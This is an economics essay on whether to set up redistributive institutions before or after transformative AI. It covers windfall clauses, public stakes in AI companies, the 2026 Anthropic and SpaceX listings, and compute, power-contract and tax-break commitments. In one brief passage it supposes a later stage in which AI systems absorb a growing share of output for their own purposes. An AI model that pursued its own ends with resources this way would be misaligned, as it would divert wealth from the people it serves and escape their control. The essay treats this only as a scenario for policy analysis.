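# Whether to build redistributive institutions before transformative AI or after it

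## The decision to be made and the claim that waiting costs more

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do nearly all economically valuable work, and so to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about when to set up redistributive institutions, which are lasting arrangements, such as a law, fund, tax, registry or payment system, that move income or ownership from those who gain most to the wider public. Some want these in place before AI transforms the economy, because they expect every year of AI investment to make them costlier to introduce. Others would wait, because nobody yet knows which arrangement the new economy will need and committing early to the wrong one is expensive. The argument is no longer only academic. According to the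 British magazine Prospect, Donald Trump said in June 2026 that he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public".

Redistribution gets harder as wages' share of output falls, because most people live on their pay and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches one. If wages make up 60 per cent of output and are taxed at 30 per cent, the state collects 18 per cent of output. If wages fall to 10 per cent of output, the same tax collects 3 per cent, and even a 100 per cent tax would collect only 10 per cent. Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that if total output grows enough, wages could hold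 their level while their share falls, and the old taxes would go on raising money. Even then, capital income would be very large and would probably go to few people.

### The mechanisms

Korinek and Lockwood sort the main proposals by the period in which each makes sense. They imagine a preparatory period, then a first stage in which human work loses its economic importance but people are still the consumers, and then a second stage in which AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

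| Mechanism | What it does | Place in Korinek and Lockwood's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Pays everyone a regular sum in cash, without conditions | The uniform payment that the taxes finance |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Holds assets for a state, which spends or distributes the returns | Preparatory |
| Universal basic capital | Gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as shares, rather than only cash | Preparatory |
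| Windfall clause | Binds an AI company in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits | Preparatory |
| Tax on capital | Takes part of the income from assets, or of their value | Supporting role in the first stage, main role in the second |
| Compute tax | Charges the owners or users of computing hardware | Mainly the second stage |
| Token tax | Charges the use of AI models by the amount of text or other output they produce | First stage, on final consumers only |

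The windfall clause is a contract, not a law. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, sketched a schedule that works like income tax brackets, with a company's profits measured against gross world product, the world economy's total output. A signatory would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the slice between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In a longer report of the same name, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) use 1 per cent of world output as a rough threshold for "windfall" profits and call such profits unlikely but not implausible. Under the schedule, a company that earned a tenth of world output would give away about 18 per cent of its profits. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* understates the gift by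 putting it at about 1.8 per cent of profits, when 1.8 per cent is its share of world output.

### Four costs under one word

People who call an early institution "cheaper" may mean any of four costs, and the four fall on different people.

Administration and design means drafting the rules, deciding who qualifies, valuing what the state intends to tax and paying out the money. This work does not obviously grow with AI. Weinzierl thinks the tax changes that Korinek and Lockwood want are close to existing practice and would be easy to introduce if governments came to need them, since most rich countries already have a value-added tax and most countries tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. Korinek and Lockwood partly agree. They doubt that moving from wage taxes to consumption taxes would be very disruptive, and they think the corporate income tax could grow into a tax on AI systems.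 Payments to people may be harder to set up. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that a universal income would need massive new infrastructure and contentious choices about eligibility and oversight, whereas unemployment insurance already exists in all fifty American states. But that system struggled during the COVID-19 shock, and some claimants waited months for their benefits. Building or repairing a payment system during a crisis may cost a government no more than doing so earlier, but the people who need the money wait longer for it.

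The burden on owners is what shareholders, founders and lenders give up. This is a transfer, so the public gains whatever they lose, and a larger burden is bad only for the owners. Tech Policy Press has published the argument that giving up a small slice of equity now may be "cheaper" for AI companies than punitive regulation, antitrust action or a forced break-up later. That may well be right, but it covers only the companies' costs. Citizens who would have preferred a break-up could consider the same deal a bad one.

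Lost investment is a different kind of loss, because when a tax stops a company from building something useful, nobody gets the output it would have produced. Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return on capital, the risk-adjusted return an investor needs before investing at all, from economic rent, which is income above that. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, while a tax on rent does not. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since a huge profit may be pure rent or the reward for a gamble that most investors lost. Waiting does not clearly increase the loss. A tax introduced after a data centre is built cannot prevent its construction, although investors who expect such a tax may not build the next one.

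The remaining cost is political effort: the votes, organising and bargaining it takes to pass a law and then to keep it.

Waiting can raise one cost of redistribution without raising another. Suppose a state wants 2 per cent of an AI company's shares. The stake is worth $200 million when the company is worth $10 billion, and $20 billion when it is worth $1 trillion. The burden on owners is a hundred times larger in dollars, though it is still 2 per cent of what they have. Administration hardly changes, because the statute need not be any longer. Whether investment suffers depends on what investors expected, and whether the law is harder to pass depends on who can now block it.

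### The claim that waiting costs more

The case for acting early has three steps. First, each new model generation and each new megawatt of data centres adds owners, contracts and political influence. Second, these additions raise one or more of the four costs. Therefore, the same institution costs more later than it would have earlier. This argument often uses the term lock-in, which means a state of affairs that has become costly to change because people have signed contracts, made investments and formed expectations that depend on it.

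Computing power is clearly growing fast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the cumulative computing power used to train and run the leading models doubles every six months. At that pace, the total would be sixteen times as large by the time a law that takes two years to pass was enacted. But the argument depends on the growth of ownership, contracts and influence, which may grow much more slowly than computing power or may jump at particular moments, such as a stock market listing. The first step of the argument therefore needs separate evidence.

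O'Keefe and colleagues want the windfall clause in force before any company has a serious prospect of windfall profits, because promising to share profits that are unlikely to arrive costs a company little. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to distribute the gains from AI. In *The Missing Institution*, she argues that public stakes in AI companies work only if public bodies move "before capital lock-in", and warns that the window may close quickly.

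Most of the others worry about politics. Sterri's *AI and the Transition Paradox* explains the mechanism most plainly. It argues that ordinary people won welfare states and shorter hours through struggle, and that much of their strength came from being able to stop production by striking. As AI replaces workers, strikes become less of a threat and unions weaken. With less revenue from wages and no pressure from below, governments are likelier to cut spending than to fund something new, so new institutions become harder to win as the need for them grows. Huang and Manning reach a similar conclusion in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* by looking at owners. By the time redistribution becomes necessary, they argue, those who control the AI economy may be able to avoid serious taxation. They propose predistribution, which means spreading capital and skills before the inequality appears.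 In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats a version of this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. How much to spend now on avoiding that outcome depends heavily on whether it is a tail risk or the expected course of events.

Korinek and Lockwood also favour early action. They conclude that a gradual and deliberate transition "may generate higher welfare" than radical reform after the disruption. They are right to hedge, because their formal results concern tax rates that stay constant over time, and much of the analysis concerns economies that have already settled down. These results cannot be used to rank an early reform against a late one, so their view on timing is an informed judgement.

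*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) comes closest to stating the claim in full. It introduces the same wealth tax into a computer model of the British economy at later and later dates and compares inequality at the end of each run. Final inequality rises with delay, and each year of delay adds more than the one before, because fortunes keep growing on their own returns until the tax begins. This supports the idea that delay is costly, with two limits. First, the income of AI owners in the model rests on assumed mark-ups, not estimates from data, and the results about ownership depend on leaving out trade in goods. Second, the experiment measures inequality, which is not one of the four costs. It shows that a given tax achieves less when it starts late, but not that the tax is harder to administer, does more damage to investment or is harder to pass.

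### The claim that early commitment fixes the wrong mechanism

The case for waiting starts from uncertainty about where the money will end up. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, suggest that the AI laboratories may absorb most of the value, that models may become cheap commodities and leave the profits to the companies that design and make chips, or that most firms in the economy may earn more with fewer employees. A tax on any one of these may push revenue to another part of the supply chain. A state that has built its new social contract on that tax would then have the wrong institution and a constituency that defends it. Leicht and Ball also argue that public trust in government is already low, and that a leader who promises a grand settlement and cannot deliver it could destroy what trust remains.

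Korinek and Lockwood's sequence illustrates this objection. A compute tax passed today would discourage investment in data centres throughout the first stage, when a consumption tax could raise the money with less damage. A consumption tax would fail in the second stage, because AI systems would absorb resources without buying anything the tax covers. A government that made either tax permanent would therefore have the wrong one in one of the stages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likewise compares proposals across several degrees of automation, from AI as a tool people use to AI that does every essential task, and nobody knows which degree to plan for or for how long.

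Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In a 2024 paper, the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, recommends basing labour policy on the recent past and present, because policymakers' current beliefs about future jobs will very probably turn out wrong. The Argument gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who suggested about a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to people who did not need it.

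*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, disputes the political step in this argument, that redistribution becomes harder to pass with delay. It argues that Americans got the New Deal under pressure from strikes and populist movements, and that a settlement AI companies draft before the public has decided what it wants would lack both legitimacy and a coalition to enforce it. Yelizarova favours early planning but agrees that the major welfare systems came after breakdown, when the consequences of doing nothing had become too severe. If a crisis makes redistribution easier to pass, waiting reduces the political effort required, and the argument fails at this step. Sterri would reply that the workers in those earlier crises could still strike.

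Both sides favor doing something now. Leicht and Ball want better economic statistics and would shift some tax from payrolls to AI capital without raising more in total. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* warns that a government that waits for the crisis will adopt whatever idea is at hand, and proposes triggers that start payments only when measured unemployment passes a set level. The two sides disagree about which early steps leave later choices open, and public ownership is the hard case. Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because they need no forecast of how far AI will go. The shares pay little if AI stalls and a great deal if it does not. But choosing them requires some forecast of which companies will profit, and Leicht and Ball say nobody has one. A fund that held shares across the whole market would have to guess less, but it would have a smaller stake in the winners.

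### The order of the decision

Someone who has to choose a date, or judge another person's choice, can take the questions in this order:

1. How much more a public share of AI companies costs as their value rises, and who bears the difference.
2. How much lock-in data centres, power contracts and tax breaks create.
3. Whether governments can tax AI capital at less cost to investment before companies build it or afterwards.
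4. Whether the public's bargaining power falls as AI improves.
5. How those costs of waiting compare with option value, which is what it is worth to delay a commitment that is hard to undo until more is known.
6. What happened in places that wrote the rules before the money came.
7. Which parts of an institution to build now, and which to leave open.

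## How rising company values change the cost of a public share

As an AI company grows, a public stake in it costs the owners more dollars, though not a larger share of what they own. A young company is cheap because it will probably fail, so the dollar figure is a poor measure of the cost of delay. Suppose investors value a company at $50 billion because they see a 5 per cent chance that it will be worth $1 trillion and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise. Giving up 10 per cent of the company would cost the owners $5 billion today, or $100 billion after it succeeds. Since the chance of success is only 5 per cent, the average loss if they wait is also $5 billion.

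The result holds whatever numbers are chosen. If a company has a probability p of being worth V, it is worth pV today, leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk. Taking a share s now costs the owners spV. If the government waits, the owners lose sV with probability p, an expected cost of spV. The public also receives the same amount on average either way. A stake taken today is worth $5 billion, but has a nineteen in twenty chance of becoming worthless. Taking 10 per cent only from companies that have succeeded raises the same amount on average, and the government does not have to guess which companies will succeed.

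All this assumes that a later levy is as likely to happen as an early one. If owners think the government has only an even chance of ever acting, waiting halves their expected cost from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the public's expected gain falls by the same amount. A campaign against a levy costs roughly the same whatever the company is worth, so owners who stand to lose $100 billion have much more reason to pay for one than owners who stand to lose $5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a tax on AI windfalls to be much harder to pass once a successful company has the money to fight it.

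### What the windfall clause gains from an early signature

The windfall clause is the best-known attempt to act while success is still unlikely. It is based on a company's yearly pre-tax profits, including those of subsidiaries, as a share of world output. When O'Keefe and colleagues drew up the brackets, they estimated that only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output.

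O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what signing would cost a company. A company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. For a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning that much, they put the present cost of paying that sum every year for ever at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

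The estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. It reduces each payment by a tenth for every year of delay, equivalent to a rate of about 11 per cent, and at 10 per cent the cost would be about $1.1 billion. More importantly, the estimate is small for the same reason that the company in the first example was cheap. If the company wins, the same promise is worth about $4.9 trillion in 2060 on the same assumptions, but it is paid out of profits worth about $50 trillion, so the owners give up a tenth both when the promise is made and in 2060.

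Signing early has a legal advantage. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable and use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 per cent of a year's taxable income, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by what directors could expect when they signed. They compare it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it. A promise to give away a remote windfall should pass the same test, but a promise to give away hundreds of billions that the company already expects to earn might fail, particularly because a fast-growing company's expected earnings far exceed its current income. This argument applies only to voluntary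 gifts, since a legislature does not need the directors' permission.

The ease of signing early is also a weakness. Managers have a duty to their shareholders, so they will sign more readily the less likely they think a windfall is, and the first companies to sign may be ones that will never owe anything. One variant of the clause would keep the expected cost equal across companies by letting those with better prospects pledge less, but this would give the largest discount to the companies most likely to pay. Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed. For the clause to work, every plausible winner therefore has to sign, and each will need a reason to do so.

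### Why competitors might all sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find such a reason in the danger of the race. In their model, several companies compete to build transformative AI, and only one can win. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. Enmity measures how much a company minds a rival's victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the disaster). When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A company with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance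 of disaster.

Now suppose that all the companies promise to give away half of the prize, and that their dislike of the good causes that would receive it is 0.3 on the same scale. Half of the prize now goes to the same causes whoever wins, so losing matters less and the companies cut fewer corners. In the model, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. Giving half away lowers the prize's value to the winner from 1 to 0.85, but the winner's expected payoff still rises from 0.4 to 0.58 (0.85 times 0.68), and the losers gain too.

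A company joins when the race is dangerous enough and it does not dislike the recipients too much. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and neither knowing who is ahead, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as their dislike of the donations is no more than about 0.4. Companies will accept recipients they like less when they have more competitors or are more evenly matched. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by signing. To stop companies from waiting for others to go first, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. This also removes the worry about investors moving to non-signatories. The proposal leaves open what happens if one competitor, perhaps in another country, refuses.

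Bova and colleagues compare a clause signed before anyone knows which company is ahead with one signed after everyone knows, and they find that the later clause is often easier to negotiate. Once the companies know who leads, they can pledge just enough to make the leader fully safe, whereas an early clause may require a larger pledge than necessary. When rivalry is very intense, the early clause has a small advantage. Bova and colleagues still recommend preparing early, because drafting the clause and persuading every competitor takes time.

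The paper uses the same comparison to argue that an early promise is credible. Companies that learn where they stand in the race would usually rather keep the clause than have none, although the leader would prefer a weaker one. In the paper's formulas, a leader that would have chosen a safety level of 0.9 without the clause, and whose dislike of the donations is set at 0.3, would agree to give away at most a third of the prize.

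That shows why a company would stay in the clause during the race. Once it has won safely, it has nothing more to gain by paying, and the model assumes that it pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company as one safeguard. Shares that a public fund already owns are harder to withhold than a payment due after victory, which is a better argument for an early stake than its price.

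### Risk and the price of a stake

Owners who dislike risk might also sell a claim for less than its expected value while the outcome is uncertain. A founder whose whole fortune is in the $50 billion company would probably accept much less than $5 billion in cash for a tenth of the company, which has a 5 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion. The government could offer $1 billion, and both sides might be pleased with the deal.

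However, the founder can offer the same claim to other buyers. A venture fund with stakes in hundreds of companies can absorb the failures, and competition among such funds pushes the price towards $5 billion. A government gets a discount only where such funds are absent, which is most likely in a company's first years, when nobody can distinguish it from thousands of others. The discount has probably gone by the time politicians have heard of an AI company.

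A public stake in AI companies works as insurance because it pays most if AI succeeds and wages fall, which is when people will need the money. A levy that was certain to arrive later would insure them equally well, so the case for holding the shares early depends on how likely that levy is.

### The transitional gains trap

Delay has a clearer effect on who pays. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, tried to explain why many government programmes that should help an industry seem to leave its members no better off. Suppose a city limits the number of taxi licences. The first holders earn more than other drivers, and they keep the gain when they sell, because the price of a licence rises until a buyer can expect only an ordinary living after paying for it. If the city then abolishes the limit, the loss falls on drivers who paid full price and never earned more than usual. Carden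 and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, emphasise that these drivers will fight hard to keep the limit, even though it now gives them only a normal return.

The same thing can happen with an AI company, because a share price already includes the profits that buyers expect. Suppose that after the company in the example has succeeded, a pension fund buys 1 per cent of it from a founder for $10 billion. The government then takes a tenth of every holding. The fund loses $1 billion, and the founder loses nothing on the shares already sold. If the obligation had existed from the start, the fund would have paid the founder only about $9 billion for the same shares. The government collects $100 billion either way, but each sale before the levy shifts part of the burden from the seller, who made the gain, to the buyer.

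Later buyers have only a partial grievance. If they thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the levy, they would have paid 3 per cent less for the shares, or $9.7 billion in this case, and the levy would cost them $0.7 billion more than they had allowed for. Politicians openly discussed public stakes in AI companies during 2026, so anyone who bought that year had some warning. A government can still tax the founder's $10 billion through a tax on capital gains or wealth, but it needs the tax to be in force when the founder sells, or needs the founder to stay in the country.

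Tullock later applied this point to public funds, arguing that if the gain goes to whoever first holds the rights, the public should hold them first. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986) argues that Alaska could have given every citizen a transferable certificate for an equal share of its future oil royalties, about one part in 157,000. Citizens would then have captured the value of the oil themselves, whereas Tullock thought the state spent much of it on projects worth less than they cost.

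A tenth of the $50 billion AI company, shared among 340 million people, is worth about $15 each. If the company succeeds, the same tenth is worth about $294 each. Many people given a certificate they could sell would take the $15, and those who needed money most would probably sell first. Other investors would then hold the claims when wages fell. A public fund barred from selling avoids this, but citizens have to trust its managers, which Tullock was reluctant to do.

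### The share offerings of 2026

The extent of the trap depends on how many shares early owners have already sold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Its last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The table shows what a tenth of the company would have cost its owners at each price.

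| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Value of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | $965 billion | $96.5 billion |
| 18 November, offer price of $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion | about $150 billion |
| 19 November, opening price of $111.50 | about $2 trillion | about $200 billion |
| 19 November, closing price of $97.17 | about $1.75 trillion | about $175 billion |

The cost in dollars doubled in six months and fell by about $25 billion within a day.

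Most of Anthropic's owners before the offering still owned it afterwards. About 956 million of the 980 million shares sold were new, and Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company's seven founders sold just over 23 million shares, worth about $2 billion, and that Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

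The public offering sold about 5.8 per cent of the company, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A 10 per cent levy at the offer price would have taken about $140 billion, excluding employees' options, and only about $8 billion of that would have come from buyers in the offering. Nearly all the rest would have come from founders, staff and earlier investors. Some of the earlier investors paid a high price in May, but at the offer price their shares had already risen about 50 per cent.

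Lenders had also shared in the rise. Anthropic lost $104 billion on paper in the first nine months of 2026, and A News attributes $94.3 billion of that to financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did. A levy on shares would miss these claims unless the law also covered notes that had not yet been converted.

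SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. It raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion once the banks running the sale had taken up their extra shares, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. OpenAI has not listed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a value of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped in a plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. At OpenAI's own asking price, the cost of a tenth of the company fell by at least $15 billion between September and December.

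The burden of a public share will shift to new investors as early holders sell. Large shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing, and then their shares pass gradually to pension funds, index funds and individual savers. This timing has little to do with the release of new AI models or the growth of data-centre power capacity. A government worried about who bears the burden should watch the dates on which founders, staff and early investors may sell.

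### Levies that spare later buyers

A levy could apply only to new shares, so that people who have already paid full price owe little. If the law required a company to give a public fund one share for every nine it sold, buyers would know this and pay less, and the cost would fall on the company and its existing owners. But this would raise much less than a levy on all shares. A tenth of Anthropic's whole offering would have been about $8 billion, compared with $140 billion for a tenth of the company. The levy would also reduce the money Anthropic was raising to invest, and the company could avoid it by borrowing instead. Lindhe and Södersten (2016), in *Dividend Taxation and the Cost of New Share Issues*, note that earlier research generally agrees that dividend taxes raise the cost of investment paid for with new shares, though estimates of the size differ widely. They trace much of the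 difference to whether shareholders can withdraw their original investment tax-free. A levy taken when the shares are issued gives them no such relief.

The other way is to tax only profits above a threshold. In *Neutral Taxation of Shareholder Income*, Sørensen analyses a Norwegian proposal to tax income from shares after deducting what the money would have earned in a safe investment. He shows that the tax does not discourage investment if the state gives full relief for losses. If the deduction depends on what each shareholder paid, the pension fund that bought at $10 billion could earn a safe return on $10 billion before it owed any tax, while a founder who paid almost nothing would owe tax on nearly the whole gain.

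In the original example, an investor who buys the whole company for $50 billion gains $950 billion if it succeeds and loses $50 billion if it fails. A 10 per cent tax collects $95 billion in the first case and refunds $5 billion in the second. Since success has a 5 per cent chance, the state expects to collect $4.75 billion and refund $4.75 billion, so on average the tax raises nothing from an investor who paid a fair price. Its revenue comes from founders and others who acquired their shares for less than they were worth, so it has to be in force before they sell. The refunds are politically difficult, because a government would have to send money to investors in failed AI companies. If it refused, the tax would discourage people from investing in risky companies.

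The windfall clause puts its threshold on the company's profits instead, and the threshold is too high to affect most of the profits that recent buyers paid for. It is set as a share of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year, so a company owes nothing until it earns more than about $100 billion a year, and the 20 per cent rate begins at about $1 trillion. An investor who accepts a 5 per cent yearly return could pay $1.5 trillion for a company expected to earn $75 billion a year, which is below the threshold. Buyers at Anthropic's offer price may also have been paying for a small chance of much larger profits. A clause signed now would take part of those larger profits but none of the ordinary profits that could justify the price by themselves.

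## How data centres, power contracts and tax breaks add to the cost of waiting

When shares in AI companies are sold, the burden of a late levy moves to the buyers. Data centres raise a different problem because the companies that build or rent them sign contracts for chips, buildings, electricity and grid connections, some of which run for twenty years, and governments add tax breaks that can last as long. Somebody would lose money if the terms of any of these commitments changed, but only some of the commitments make a redistributive tax or fund costlier to introduce later.

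An AI model locks in very little, because companies replace their models within months, often at lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The computing capacity a company has ordered to train and run a model outlasts that model.

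### Computing contracts

Anthropic's spending commitments are unusually well documented because it had to disclose its contracts when it sold shares to the public. In early November it put them at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

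Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead because it is scarce. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes how demand exceeded those bookings in the third quarter, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned that a company that orders too much capacity may not earn enough to pay for it.

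Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported, citing an earlier draft of the prospectus, that about 80 per cent of the planned spending was under contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay for whether or not it used the capacity.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None; it pays any shortfall |
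| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | None; it pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |

None of these contracts binds a government, so Congress could tax AI companies next year whatever Anthropic has promised Google. But the contracts fix a large part of the company's costs, so a tax that ignores costs can push it into losses. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. A tax on operating profit would have taken nothing, while a token tax equal to 5 per cent of revenue would have taken $850 million and raised the loss to about $1.4 billion, unless the company could have charged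 its customers more.

If an AI company defaulted, the losses would spread well beyond its shareholders. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent helps them borrow to build. Each new lease therefore adds landlords and lenders who would lose money if a tax on revenue led Anthropic to default.

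A public fund that held Anthropic shares would face a different problem, because landlords, suppliers and lenders have to be paid before shareholders receive anything. More contracts make those shares riskier, but they do not make the fund harder to set up.

### Power plants and grid connections

Electricity contracts last longer than most computing contracts. Some of Anthropic's contracts for dedicated power and data centres have initial terms of 20 years, during which the price rises each year and Anthropic pays the full cost of fuel. According to Global Data Center Hub, the contracts have these terms because nobody will finance a gas-fired plant for one customer unless that customer promises to pay for decades.

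Technology companies signed several such contracts in October 2026 alone. Amazon agreed to buy power for 20 years in a deal that supports the expansion of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant (Mirza, 2026, *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*). Oracle agreed to buy power from the Point Beach plant (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations*). Google signed the largest contract, for 3,590 megawatts from Constellation Energy, which also owns Calvert Cliffs.

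A power contract does not necessarily add generating capacity. According to Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US*, Google will buy 890 megawatts for 20 years from reactors that Constellation will upgrade, with the first deliveries in 2028. It will buy the other 2,700 megawatts for 15 years from no particular plant, which gives Constellation's existing plants a guaranteed income. Only a quarter of the deal adds capacity, so counting the whole contract as new capacity overstates the addition by a factor of four.

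The public can end up paying for these commitments through its electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid in thirteen eastern and midwestern states, fell 6,831 megawatts short of the future generating capacity it needed in its July 2026 auction. It then proposed to buy up to that amount through commitments of as long as 15 years. The new plants don't have to be running until 2032 or 2033, so the payments could continue until the late 2040s. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between states, accepted the plan in September but suspended it until February 2027. One of the unresolved questions is how PJM will divide the cost among local utilities.

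Who pays for grid connections affects how much a later tax on data centres could cost households. Suppose a utility builds a power line for a data centre and recovers the cost from all its customers over thirty years. If a new tax leads the owner to close the data centre after ten years, households go on paying for a line that nobody needs. If the owner has already paid for the line, the closure costs households much less. Settling the rules on who pays for connections early therefore makes later redistribution safer, although these rules are not themselves redistributive institutions.

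Pennsylvania has gone some way towards this. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) sets out the state's model terms for customers that need more than 50 megawatts. Such a customer pays for any grid upgrade the utility would not otherwise have needed, commits for at least five years after an initial build-up of three to five years, and owes minimum charges even if it shuts down. In Oregon, a tariff taking effect in January 2027 will make new data centres of 20 megawatts or more cover the full cost of their service, according to T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff*.

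FERC commissioner David Rosner called Duke Energy's new protections for other customers "meaningful, if imperfect" and those across the country "inadequate" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

The new rules mostly exempt existing facilities. Pennsylvania lets existing large customers keep their current terms, although it applies the new ones to any extra load they add. Oregon's tariff covers new facilities. When FERC ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or reform their rules for large users, it wanted the reforms to apply prospectively, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes. Companies draw similar lines. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing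 Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company has not decided what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. A legislature that taxed data centres would also face strong pressure, including from their owners, to exempt existing ones.

### Tax exemptions and write-offs

State and local governments commit themselves directly through tax exemptions. Many American states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, passed a law in 2023 that extended its exemption from 2035 to 2040 or 2050 for companies that invested and hired enough.

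A sales tax exemption for data centre equipment applies again each time the owner replaces the chips. An owner who buys $10 billion of chips every five years from 2026 would make five purchases by 2046. At northern Virginia's sales tax rate of 6 per cent, the exemption would save the owner $600 million each time, or $3 billion in all. To start collecting the tax, a state has to repeal the exemption, and it may have to pay compensation where it has signed an agreement with a particular company. Waiting to create a fund does not itself create such an obligation, and a state exemption does not prevent Congress from introducing a federal tax.

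Federal write-offs reduce revenue more now but constrain future policy less. An Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times reports that American companies' pre-tax profits grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in a year, while taxes on those profits fell sharply. Officials had expected some decline, because recent changes let companies deduct more of their investment from taxable profits. A 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment, including chips, in the year they buy it.

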